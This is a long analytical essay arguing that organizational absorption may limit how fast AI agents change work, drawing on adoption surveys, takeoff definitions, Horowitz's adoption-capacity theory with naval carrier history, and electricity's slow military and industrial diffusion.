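# Organizational limits on deploying AI agents, and what they imply for the speed of AI takeoff

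## What it means for institutions, not capability, to set the pace

AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and limited human direction. An agent might read a folder of documents, write and run code, and email the result to a colleague. Organizations give agents much less work than agents appear able to do. In March 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared what language models could do in US computer and mathematical jobs with what people used Claude for. A language model could in theory at least double the speed of 94% of the tasks in those jobs, but the Claude use the researchers observed covered 33%.

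The true gap is probably smaller. The 94% rests on 2023 ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues of whether a model could double the speed of a task, which is easier than doing the task without a person. The 33% leaves out every model except Claude and gives half weight to tasks that a person and Claude do together, so a programmer who used Claude that way for everything would score only about 50%. But measurement can't easily explain why the researchers had not seen Claude authorizing drug refills and sending prescription details to pharmacies, which is one of Anthropic's examples of work a language model could speed up. The obstacles are presumably law, pharmacy software and the need for a human check.

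Gaps like this raise the question of what will set the pace of the AI transition, the period over which AI takes on a large part of the work that people do now. It could be what agents can do, or how fast institutions (firms, armies, government agencies, the AI laboratories themselves) reorganize to use them. An institution sets the pace on a task when the present agent can already do it but sits unused, so that a better agent would not bring forward the date of the handover. Capability sets the pace when the institution is ready but the agent keeps getting the work wrong. The answer can differ from task to task and from year to year, and some cases will be mixed, since a much better agent may need less reorganization around it.

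By late 2026, agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a working day or more. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded half the time on tasks that take people nearly five hours. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, estimates that this task length doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would reach roughly sixteen hours after a year.

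### Four steps from ability to use

Sarma and colleagues at RAND point out that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different things. The team separates a capability's existence from its deployment, and its deployment from the transformation of society. To understand the pace of change inside organizations, we also need to divide deployment into access, adoption and absorption, because people can have access to a capability that their employer has not adopted, and an employer can adopt a technology without absorbing it.

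In an invented example, an insurer's claims department takes ten working days from receiving a car damage claim to paying it. People work on the claim for two hours. The rest of the time is spent waiting for a photograph, a supervisor's signature, and the weekly payment run.

The capability exists once a model inside an AI laboratory, given the right tools, can read the claim, check it against the policy, detect that the photograph is missing and work out the payment, though nobody at the insurer knows this yet. Access comes when the laboratory starts selling the model. Any claims handler with a browser and a credit card can then use it, and perhaps a few quietly do, on their own accounts.

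Adoption is the decision to acquire or permit a technology, and the start of its use. The insurer signs a contract, and the handlers start using the agent to summarize repair estimates and draft letters. If this halves their two hours of work on a claim, the claim takes ten working days minus one hour.

Absorption means reorganizing work, roles, rules and training so that an organization can get the technology's full benefit. The insurer has to decide which claims the agent may settle alone and up to what sum, who is responsible for a wrongful refusal, and whether the supervisor still signs. Somebody has to connect the agent to the policy database and make sure it shows medical records only to staff who may see them. The handlers learn to deal with disputes and to check samples of the agent's decisions, and the accounts office starts paying daily. After these changes, a simple claim might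 take an afternoon. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) sorts this work into data, identity and access, security, governance, change management and cost, and argues that choosing the model is a small part of the total. Costa's breakdown of effort is illustrative rather than measured, and Costa works for HCLTech, a technology services firm that sells such deployments.

Two insurers could buy the same agent on the same day and get very different results. The difference between them is usually called absorptive capacity, which the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined as an organization's ability to recognize, assimilate and apply new knowledge from outside. Costa argues that differences in results must come from absorptive capacity because nearly everyone can now buy the leading models, but models also suit some firms' work better than others'. Michael Horowitz's theory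 of adoption capacity makes a related argument about armed forces.

Most published figures on AI in business measure adoption, and they differ because their sources count different things. The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. In the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, 24.6% said they had, up from 17.3% the previous November, according to the series in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Ramp, which runs a spending platform for companies, found that 55.9% of the businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, warns against treating either number as the adoption rate, because one company may pay for subscriptions that its staff rarely use, while another relies on free tools and has no payments to count.

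The Census average also combines different rates for large and small firms. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the same survey up to October and shows that about 41% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, against 21% to 23% of firms with fewer than 20. In finance and insurance the rate was 33.9% in the spring, according to Census figures relayed by Your AI Reference (2026). The imaginary insurer would count as a user if one handler used AI to draft one letter.

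Agents in particular have spread less far. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue reported scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22%, even though agents improved a great deal that year. The shares are lower within particular lines of work, ranging from 12% in IT to 3% in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, which draws on the same survey.

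Direct measurements of absorption are scarce, so researchers look for its effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, and the executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. These results are consistent with firms adopting AI without absorbing it, but also with AI not yet being very useful. Those three years also ended before the agents of late 2026 existed.

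### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

Forecasters use "takeoff" for the period around AI's arrival at human level, when change might become very fast. The term covers both capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff. Capabilities takeoff is how quickly AI's abilities grow during that period. Impact takeoff is how quickly AI's actual effect grows in a given domain, such as claims handling or the economy as a whole.

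One well-known measure, from Tom Davidson's model of takeoff, is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. This concerns capabilities only, because of the word "could". If every insurer in the world banned AI tomorrow and kept the ban for twenty years, and the laboratories carried on as before, AI would still pass the 20% mark on the same day. (The word "readily" does let organizations in by a side door. A task that AI could take over only after years of redesign would not count as readily automatable.)

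Calling a takeoff "gradual" or "abrupt" is therefore unclear without saying what is changing. In a gradual capabilities takeoff, each AI system is somewhat better than the last over several years, so people encounter weaker systems before stronger ones. In an abrupt one, the same progress takes months or less. Nick Bostrom's scale, which Sarma and colleagues summarize, also describes the speed of a capabilities takeoff. It classifies the move from human-level AI to superintelligence as slow if it takes decades to centuries, moderate if it takes months to years, and fast if it takes minutes to days.

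It makes sense to judge the speed of AI's impact against the time people need to respond. If AI changes an industry over fifteen years, workers retire, schools change what they teach, and legislators get several attempts at a law. If most of the change falls within a year or two, little of that can happen. The RAND review also includes Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas world output has lately grown by around 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Even a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition would therefore be an upheaval, and two people who both expect a slow takeoff may expect very different amounts of change over a decade.

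The two takeoffs can also happen at different speeds. Suppose that within a year agents go from being able to do a fifth of the claims department's tasks to being able to do all of them, but the insurer rebuilds only one product line a year for ten years. In claims handling, the capabilities takeoff is then abrupt and the impact takeoff gradual. Now suppose that agents stop improving, but a rival has cut its settlement time to an afternoon, and every insurer rebuilds its department within eighteen months to keep up. The impact takeoff is then abrupt even though capabilities haven't progressed. Sarma and colleagues describe both combinations for the economy at large. They note that some people find fast capabilities with slow diffusion (the spread of a technology's use among people or organizations) especially worrying, since outsiders would see little of what the laboratories had until somebody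 chose to deploy it.

### The lag and the overhang

The absorption lag is the time between agents being able to do a task and organizations using them for it. The deployment overhang is the share of all tasks that agents could do but organizations do not yet use them for. If agents become able to do another *g* percent of all tasks each year, and organizations take *L* years to hand over each task, the overhang settles at about *g* × *L* percent. At 10% a year and a three-year lag, it is 30% of all tasks. If capability speeds up to 20% a year and the lag stays at three years, the overhang climbs to 60%, so a growing overhang does not prove that institutions are getting slower.

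Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses "deployment overhang" to mean that models can handle more independence than they exercise in practice. It measures how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. The typical stretch was about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas an effect of capability alone should have come in jumps. Users also gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. New users let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. This looks like an absorption lag for one person using one tool. The evidence is only suggestive, because the product was also improving and the longest stretches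 shortened somewhat after mid-January as many new users joined.

OpenAI prefers the term "capability overhang", which *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them at scale. Elsewhere OpenAI measures this gap by comparing typical users with the heaviest users, which assumes that typical users have as much work worth handing to AI as the heaviest users do.

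Both companies sell AI, so a theory that blames slow customers rather than the product suits them. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quoted in February, suspected that talk of a capability gap was a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacked a clear fit between its product and what people want. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticizes OpenAI for not wanting to acknowledge that AI may not be ready for use everywhere. A task belongs in the overhang only if an agent could do it where it arises, with that department's messy files, at a tolerable cost and error rate. If an agent would wrongly refuse one claim in fifty, an insurer that doesn't let it refuse claims has judged the product correctly and isn't lagging, and it would change its mind if the agent improved.

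Much of the disagreement about the AI transition is about how much of agents' unused ability is real and how long it will stay unused. One view is that institutions set the pace, because departments, regulators and armies will take years or decades to rebuild themselves around agents, however good the agents become. Another is that capable agents remove the limit, because a good enough agent can fit into an existing department as a new colleague would, or do the rebuilding itself, including writing the procedures and training the handlers. Others expect AI laboratories to move fast while other institutions lag, with agents speeding up AI research long before the insurer has decided what to do about the supervisor's signature.

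## Why militaries adopt some innovations quickly and others slowly

Armed forces have left a long record of absorption lags, because historians can usually date both when a weapon arrived and when an army or navy reorganized around it. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) gives an example from the mid-nineteenth century, when every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move large forces quickly, and other armies then reorganized to do the same. Horowitz's earlier book, *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), proposes adoption-capacity theory to explain why some innovations spread quickly among states and others hardly spread at all. According to the theory, the pace depends on how much money and reorganization an innovation demands.

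Horowitz defines a major military innovation as a major change in how leading armed forces fight, meant to get more power from the resources they have. A new weapon alone doesn't qualify. A navy that buys an aircraft carrier and uses it to find targets for its battleships hasn't adopted the innovation. Similarly, an insurer can buy an AI agent and use it only to draft letters.

A military's adoption time runs from what Horowitz calls the demonstration point, when somebody's use of the innovation makes its full potential reasonably clear to everyone else. For nuclear weapons that was the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the summary of Horowitz's book in Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*. Other states can then copy the innovation, look for a way to counter it, form alliances because of it, or stay neutral. AI agents have had no single demonstration point, so it is harder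 to say when an organization that makes little use of them became a late adopter.

### Money and organizational capital

Financial intensity is mainly the technology's cost per unit, but it also depends on whether anyone besides militaries wants to buy it. Merchants wanted to ship goods quickly, so dense railway networks spread around the world and no army could keep a lead in railways for long. Stealth aircraft are expensive and have only military buyers, and few states have managed to copy them.

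Organizational capital is harder to define. Horowitz calls it "a virtual stockpile of change assets", meaning whatever lets an armed force alter its doctrine, education and training when warfare changes. It has three parts.

The breadth of an organization's critical task focus is how widely it defines its job. *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Horowitz, 2010) gives the US Army in Vietnam as an example of a narrow focus. The army had come to treat overwhelming firepower as its task rather than a means, which made it harder to take up counterinsurgency. Openness to experiment is how much an organization spends on trying out methods that might disrupt its current ones. Organizational age is the time since the state last changed regime or lost a major war, so even a very old army counts as young after a major defeat. As an organization ages, more people can veto changes and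 more careers depend on skill at the existing methods.

Horowitz hypothesizes that the greater the financial intensity an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads among states and the less likely any one state is to attempt it. He hypothesizes the same about the organizational capital it requires. An attempt succeeds if the state has enough money and organizational capital, so a rich state with little organizational capital can buy all the equipment and still fail.

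The theory also holds that the first state to master an innovation gains relative power in proportion to how long it keeps its monopoly. But latecomers face lower barriers and can come out ahead once they adopt. Another review, Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, gives the example of the dreadnought, the battleship that made earlier ones obsolete. Germany started behind but gained on Britain, partly because it had no large, out-of-date fleet to rebuild or abandon.

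Combining the two requirements gives a table, which Lin-Greenberg, in *Emerging Technology + International Security*, a course at MIT, fills in as follows.

| | Low financial intensity | High financial intensity |
|---|---|---|
| **Little organizational capital needed** | Fast spread, small or short-lived effect, short first-mover advantage. *Chemical warfare* | Medium spread, fairly short first-mover advantage, favours existing powers. *Nuclear weapons* |
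| **Much organizational capital needed** | Medium spread, longer first-mover advantage, threatens existing powers. *Blitzkrieg, suicide terrorism* | Slow spread, longer first-mover advantage, large and lasting disruption. *Carrier warfare* |

Blitzkrieg belongs in the "low" column, even though tanks are expensive, because the French and British also had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft in 1940. The Germans added a way of using them together, which cost little extra for a modern army that already owned the equipment.

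The table ranks innovations but gives no dates. "Medium" could mean five years or thirty, so the table can't be used to estimate how long firms will take to absorb agents. The evidence for its entries is also uneven. Horowitz's book tests the theory on carriers, nuclear weapons, suicide terrorism and battleships (medium on both counts), but has no separate case studies of chemical warfare or blitzkrieg.

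The Yale reviewer mainly objects that organizational capital is defined so loosely that the argument risks being circular, with a state's success taken as proof that it had the capital. Horowitz tries to avoid this by measuring the three parts of organizational capital separately, using internal documents, research budgets and dates. However, he infers how much capital an innovation requires from how much the first mover had, so an unusually flexible first mover will make the innovation look more demanding than it is.

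### How Britain lost its lead in aircraft carriers

The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. Tsukamoto's *Naval Air Operation* describes its lead over Japan and the United States at that time as overwhelming, in both the number and quality of its ships. By 1939 the Royal Navy was far behind both countries.

In 1918 Britain made the Royal Air Force an independent service, which took over the navy's aircraft and pilots. The navy regained some control in 1924, but the air force still oversaw the design and production of carrier aircraft. Young men who wanted to fly now joined the air force, which promoted officers who believed in strategic bombing (van Tol 1997, *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*). The officers who might have argued for using carriers to attack had left the navy. Those who remained supported aviation, but mainly for spotting where the battleships' shells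 landed.

The US Navy kept control of its aircraft. In the early 1920s, when it had almost no carriers to practise on, officers at the Naval War College simulated carrier battles in war games. They found that carriers struck in pulses, whose power depended on how many aircraft were in the air at once, and that a fleet should attack the enemy's carriers first. In 1925 Joseph Reeves, who had run the college's tactics department, took command of the experimental carrier *Langley* to test these ideas, and worked out how to launch and land more aircraft. American crews also parked aircraft on the deck, so their carriers could operate more of them than British or Japanese carriers of the same class.

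Rear Admiral William Moffett ran the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 until his death in 1933. The bureau had its own money for engines and landing gear, and Moffett protected officers such as Reeves. From the mid-1920s, only aviators could command a carrier or a naval air station, so an ambitious officer could choose flying and still hope for a senior post.

Japan's navy reorganized for carrier aviation but didn't change its career paths to match. It fought off proposals for a separate air force, set up its own aviation department in 1927, and from 1928 trained a carrier division alongside the battle fleet. But only about 10% of Japanese naval aviators were officers, compared with about 90% of American naval pilots. When the Pacific war began, three of Japan's twelve carrier captains were former pilots. Chuichi Nagumo, who commanded the force that attacked Pearl Harbor, was not an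 aviator and largely followed his staff's advice. Tsukamoto argues that this held back both the development of Japanese carriers and their performance in battle.

The US Navy adopted carriers less smoothly than the contrast with Britain suggests. In a 1929 exercise the carrier *Saratoga* made a surprise attack on the Panama Canal, and in 1932 another carrier carried out a successful mock raid on Pearl Harbor. Jones (2026) notes in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* that the official reports on these exercises dwelt on operational shortcomings. Official doctrine still centred on battleships until the Japanese attack in December 1941 left the navy with carriers as its main offensive weapon. Even in late 1942, American carriers fought singly or in loose pairs, with improvised communications, and two of them sank in the Guadalcanal campaign. In mid-1943 the navy adopted a common doctrine, which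 let commanders move carriers between groups without retraining the crews. By early 1944 it had a system for several carriers to attack together under shared radar and fighter control.

That system came 26 years after the first carrier. Whether this was slow depends on the comparison. Breaking Defense (2023) treats carrier aviation as a revolution that ended nearly 500 years of battleship dominance in two decades.

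The limits of the aircraft also slowed adoption until the later 1930s. Van Tol points out that in the 1920s bombs could not sink battleships, and naval aircraft could not have carried bombs that did. Torpedoes could sink them, but the attack run was close to suicide. An admiral who stuck with battleships in 1925 was making a reasonable bet. The navies differed in how they used the wait. The American and Japanese navies experimented, so they had pilots, ships and ideas ready when the aircraft became good enough.

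Geography and money mattered as well. The United States had few island bases in the Pacific and needed carriers to take aircraft there. Britain had to plan for threats from Germany and Italy, and for bombers over London. The naval historian Geoffrey Till, whom Tsukamoto cites, considers this strategic environment the largest influence on naval air power between the wars. Britain's early start also became a handicap. The Washington naval treaty let Japan and the United States convert large warships into carriers, while Britain had to keep using small, old carriers for years because it couldn't afford to replace them.

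The case therefore supports Horowitz's claims about task focus and experimentation, though it can't show how much they mattered compared with geography. It gives less support to his claim about organizational age, because neither Britain nor the United States had changed regime or lost a major war for generations, so age can hardly explain why one did so much better than the other.

Later attempts to operate aircraft carriers are better examples of slow adoption. The Soviet Union tried for decades to operate them this way and failed. By 2018, China had worked on it for two decades and, in Horowitz's judgement, was only starting to become competent. Most countries have preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles, which let them threaten carriers without learning to operate their own.

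### What makes an armed force start to change

Adoption-capacity theory addresses which militaries are able to change, but not why they want to. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) explains this by combining the balance of power with the inertia of large organizations, according to Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation*. In this account, armed forces seldom change on their own. Civilian leaders have to intervene, and because they lack the expertise to write new doctrine, they depend on military mavericks who agree with them.

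Stephen Rosen disagreed in *Winning the Next War* (1991). He argued that substantial change happens when senior officers redefine how their service will fight and create paths to promotion for young officers who follow the new approach (also summarized in Small Wars Journal, 2025). According to a review quoted by the bookseller Fishpond, Rosen also found that civilian leaders have little influence and that innovation is easier in peacetime than in war.

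The US Navy's adoption of carriers supports both Rosen and Posen. Rosen cites Moffett's career path for aviators as an example. But the navy was also under outside pressure. Congress wrote the rule about aviators in command into law, and General Billy Mitchell's public campaign for air power pushed the navy to show what its aircraft could do. Japan fits Posen's theory less well. The navy minister there was always a serving officer and civilians had little say, yet the navy built a formidable carrier force. Tsukamoto even lists the absence of civilian intervention among the reasons the navy kept its aircraft. Outside pressure can also change an organization without leading it to the best use of a technology. In Britain, the big change imposed on the navy from outside was the new air force, which set carriers back by years.

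If Rosen is right about promotion, there is a limit to how fast an armed force can change, because officers take years to reach senior rank. An American lieutenant who chose flying in the mid-1920s would have reached senior rank around the time the aircraft became good enough.

### When not adopting is a choice

Suicide terrorism is important to adoption-capacity theory because it is cheap but requires organizational change. Horowitz cites an estimate of $150 for a suicide bomb, which almost any armed group can afford. But a group has to change how it recruits and trains, and it loses a member in each attack. Horowitz argues that this is why well-established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not adopt the tactic after Hezbollah's campaign in Lebanon in the early 1980s, while many younger groups did.

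Gilli and Gilli (2014) reanalysed the case in *The spread of military innovations* and concluded that it does not support the theory. They think tactical incentives explain it better, because groups turn to suicide attacks when they face an army too well equipped for them to hurt in other ways. Horowitz replied, and they answered in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz's "Adoption Capacity and the Spread of Suicide Bombing"* (Gilli and Gilli, 2015).

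Gilli and Gilli question how Horowitz measured a group's age. He subtracted its founding year from 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and collapsed a year later counted as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that adopted the tactic, 18 were founded after the September 11 attacks in 2001. They may have adopted it because they were young and flexible, or because their founders already wanted to use it. When Gilli and Gilli also accounted for how many armoured vehicles the enemy army had per hundred soldiers, the effect of age was not statistically significant by the usual standard in seven of nine models.

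Horowitz objected that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, and that a count of armoured vehicles is a poor measure of how well those targets are guarded. The vehicle data also stop in 2001, before the years when the tactic spread most. These are fair objections to the rival explanation, but they don't restore the original result, so suicide bombing is weak evidence for adoption-capacity theory. Gilli and Gilli themselves accept that organizational factors slow the spread of military innovations in general, and have argued that they do so in drone warfare.

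Their third objection, which matters most for AI, is that Horowitz's analysis treats the 192 of 233 groups that never adopted the tactic as though they all wanted to. Counting every non-user of a technology as unable to use it will make any theory that blames inability seem well supported. Some firms without AI agents may likewise have judged correctly that the product wasn't worth adopting.

Gilli and Gilli found that larger groups were at least as likely to adopt as smaller ones, though they had expected the theory to imply that smaller groups would be more likely adopters. McKinsey's survey showed a similar pattern in companies' adoption of AI agents, but a large company can pay for many pilot projects without reorganizing anything.

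### Horowitz on AI in 2018

In 2018, Horowitz applied the theory to narrow AI, meaning systems built for one constrained task, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, as a technology that makes many others possible, and judged that no armed force had yet used it in a way that counted as a military innovation.

According to the theory, Project Maven, a US programme to have algorithms analyse drone video, was easy to adopt because it sped up an existing job and threatened nobody of high status. Swarms of cheap drones would be much harder to adopt because they would shift money and prestige away from small numbers of advanced crewed aircraft. Horowitz pointed to a recent decision by the US Navy, which had tested the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. Instead of developing it into an armed aircraft,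 the navy bought a drone to refuel crewed jets.

Horowitz left open how fast military AI would spread. If it grew out of commercial products, many countries would soon have it and a lead would be hard to keep. A few powers could hold a lead for longer if the computing cost too much for most countries, or if the important uses had no civilian equivalent, as might be true of software that coordinates a whole battle. Either way, Horowitz expected the organizational demands to be significant.

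The article predicted that narrow systems would matter most over the following two decades, but general-purpose agents were on sale to anyone in less than half that time. This makes the scenario of rapid commercial spread look more likely, but it doesn't show how quickly armed forces can reorganize to use the technology.

### Where today's uses of AI belong in the table

The same two requirements can place current uses of AI, although any placing is a judgement, because organizational capital has no agreed unit.

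A chat assistant costs a monthly subscription per person, and employees can use it without changes to anyone's job, rank or budget. Like chemical warfare, it belongs in the cell where innovations spread fast and nobody keeps an advantage for long, since a competitor can buy the same assistant the same day. It may not qualify as a major innovation in Horowitz's sense. The executives who reported wide use of AI but no effect on productivity may have been describing this kind of tool.

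Having agents settle the insurer's claims from start to finish is different from using a chat assistant, even if the model is the same. The agents will cost more, but a company that can pay a claims department can probably afford them. The reorganization is the hard part, not least because the manager of two hundred claims handlers may have to argue for cutting the department to thirty. This use belongs in the same cell as blitzkrieg because its cost is low and its organizational demands are high.

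The three parts of organizational capital suggest what to look for in such a company. An insurer that sees its task as paying valid claims promptly should find the change easier than one that sees its task as supervising people who process files. A budget for running agents on old claims and comparing their decisions with the handlers' decisions also helps. A recent crisis may help too.

The obstacles to adopting a fleet of autonomous drones depend on the type of drone. Small drones made largely from commercial parts are cheap, but using thousands of them well requires new units, supply lines and training, as well as rules on who may authorize an attack. They are therefore like blitzkrieg, which required more organizational change than money. A fleet of large stealthy aircraft descended from something like the X-47B would require the same changes, and each aircraft would be very expensive,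 so it is more like carrier warfare.

Building a leading AI model is expensive, but the insurer pays the developer's costs only through the price of the service. Horowitz noted that training an algorithm takes far more computing than running it afterwards.

Uses can also move between cells. Nuclear weapons became cheaper to acquire as knowledge spread and more scientists gained experience with them. An agent that needed fewer checks and could work with the insurer's messy files as they are would require less organizational capital than today's agents do. A process run by agents would then move towards the chat assistant's cell and spread faster.

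### Why cheap but disruptive innovations favour challengers

Expensive innovations tend to favor existing powers, because most others can't afford them. A cheap innovation removes that advantage. If it also requires a lot of reorganization, adoption is limited by willingness to give up present methods, and the leading organization has the most to give up. Its people are experts in the old methods and owe their rank to them, and it has usually spent a lot on equipment that suits them. It may also see no reason to hurry, since it is winning by every familiar measure.

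A challenger that reorganizes can keep its lead for some time, because the incumbent can buy the same technology but not the changed organization. If AI agents are this kind of innovation, large insurers and large armies have reason to worry.

Horowitz took this reasoning partly from studies of business. Rebecca Henderson's work on semiconductor equipment and Clayton Christensen's on disk drives found that established firms handled gradual improvements well but often did poorly when an innovation required different routines. Gilli and Gilli point out that Christensen also describes young firms that failed at such changes and old ones that managed them, so the pattern is at most a tendency. A challenger's advantage can also be temporary. Germany used blitzkrieg to defeat France in 1940, but the countries it attacked learned from the method, and Germany lost the war. Incumbent firms also have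 customers, licences and records that a newcomer would need years to build up, which the table does not include.

### How far the theory carries over to firms

The time militaries took to absorb aircraft carriers or tanks may be a poor guide to how long businesses will take to absorb AI agents, because militaries and firms operate under different conditions.

Armed forces rarely face the test of war. The US Navy did not discover how badly its carriers worked together until 1942, whereas a firm can lose customers to a faster rival within months. Firms should therefore be quicker to notice that they are behind. Competition is less likely to reveal that a department within a firm is behind, since a claims department in a profitable insurer can go for years without a comparable test.

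An armed force also has only one source of funding. In interwar Britain, all military aircraft came out of the air force's budget, and the air force opposed giving carriers room for more of them. Naval officers could not take their ideas to anyone else. In the United States, Admiral Moffett could lobby Congress and the newspapers. By contrast, someone with a better way to handle insurance claims can take it to another insurer or to investors.

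Militaries also differ from firms in that they can't go bankrupt. The Royal Navy began the Second World War with an outdated carrier force, survived, used escort carriers supplied by the United States, and went on to develop the steam catapult and the angled flight deck. A firm that far behind its competitors might have closed. An economy can adopt a technology through new firms displacing old ones, even if no existing firm changes, but a country seldom replaces its navy. The private economy will therefore probably adopt new technology faster than military history suggests. Military history is a better guide to tax offices and other public agencies, which also have a single source of funding and can't go bankrupt, and which lack the pressure to change that war occasionally puts on militaries.

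Armies have some advantages over companies in adopting innovations. In wartime a government can spend without expecting a profit, and officers can order people to work in a new way, whereas an insurer has to persuade its staff and often its regulator.

The largest difference is that AI agents, unlike any earlier weapon, can help with their own adoption. An agent can draft the new claims procedure, sort the old records and rehearse a month of claims before anyone relies on it, whereas an aircraft carrier could not write doctrine or train pilots. The nearest precedent is probably the war games at Newport, which let the US Navy learn about carriers before it had many. Agents could make such rehearsal cheap for almost any organization. But Moffett and Congress still had to decide who would command the carriers, and they bypassed officers who stood to lose by the decision.

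## How long electricity took to change armies and factories

An aircraft carrier does one main job for one kind of organization, so a historian can work out what it cost, what a navy had to change, and when the change was complete. But AI agents built on the same model could settle car claims, sort drone video and order spare parts, and each use requires different changes from different people. Adoption-capacity theory can rank these uses one at a time, but it leaves out what they share, such as engineers and suppliers.

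Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue in *Engines of power* that this omission leads scholars of military innovation to misjudge AI. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, which economists define as one that keeps improving for a long time, has many different uses across the economy, and needs changes in other technologies to deliver its full benefits. Electric motors qualify because engineers improved them for decades, industries from printing to locomotive building used them, and they were most useful once toolmakers had redesigned their machines to suit them. Aircraft engines also improved and depended on other technologies, but they have a narrow range of uses, and there is no word like "electrification" or "computerization" for their effect on an army.

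### What electricity did for armed forces

Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology affects many aspects of military effectiveness, but only after a long delay and partly through its effect on industry. They also expect militaries backed by the strongest civilian industry to gain the most. They test these claims on electricity, mainly from the mid-nineteenth century to the end of the First World War.

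Armed forces used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio and firing guns. Even the dreadnought battleship depended on electrical range finders and communications to aim its heavy guns at long range. Contemporaries had expected electrical weapons, and magazines had predicted destructive rays and invisible currents that would blow up ammunition stores.

Electricity strengthened armies indirectly, because electrified factories could mass-produce weapons. American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined, though the size of the American economy also explains much of this output. An army could therefore benefit from electricity without changing how it operated.

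The delay varied a lot between uses. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet carried radio by 1900, and by 1914 the Royal Navy had a patchy global network. Air forces put radios in aircraft at the end of the First World War, but the radios worked badly, and Germany didn't have a fully equipped air force until 1938. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another fifteen years to integrate it fully. Senior officers opposed radio because they saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

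Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with the submarine, which reached navies in the same period but had very few civilian uses. If the same countries had different experiences with the two technologies, the period and the general character of their armed forces can't easily explain the difference. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets.

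This makes submarines look much faster, but British naval radio also took only about fourteen years to go from the first sets to a global network. Electricity as a whole took longer partly because Ding and Dafoe count the process as complete when the technology has spread across a wide range of military uses, which for electricity happened during the Second World War. A technology with dozens of uses will nearly always finish later than one with two. AI as a whole could likewise take decades to spread through an army, while some of its uses spread within a few years.

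### Why Russia could build submarines but not electrify its army

The Russian armed forces began experimenting with electricity early. Their electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from the Russian Mine School. In 1904, during the war with Japan, Russian forces jammed the radios of Japanese battleships, the first use of electronic countermeasures in combat. The military also trained scientists, paid for research and subsidized Russian firms.

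Ten years later, one of the two main Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians lacked the equipment and the people to encrypt their messages, so the Germans could read their marching orders. The Germans won and captured 100,000 men.

Ding and Dafoe blame the weakness of Russia's electrical industry. Russia had no leading electrical company of its own and imported high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, which its factories could not make when war cut off the supply. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. But submarines needed only a small group of specialists, which Russia had. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. In the Black Sea, its submarines sank or captured 25 ships.

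The comparison is imperfect because the submarines belonged to the navy and it was the army that lost at Tannenberg, so a difference between the two services could explain part of the gap. The defeat at Tannenberg also had many causes. Russian submarines, too, suffered from the weak electrical industry, since they relied on Germany for engines.

American evidence more directly supports the claim that armies depended on civilian industry. In the years before 1914, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants roughly $40 a month, while private companies paid about $100 for similar skills, so the army struggled to keep its electricians. The army had also built its coastal forts around direct current. As civilian utilities moved to alternating current, separate military power systems became expensive, and the army adopted the civilian standard.

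### From one steam engine to a motor on each machine

Factories give a better measure of the delay because statisticians recorded their horsepower and output. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American factories distributed power before electricity. One steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

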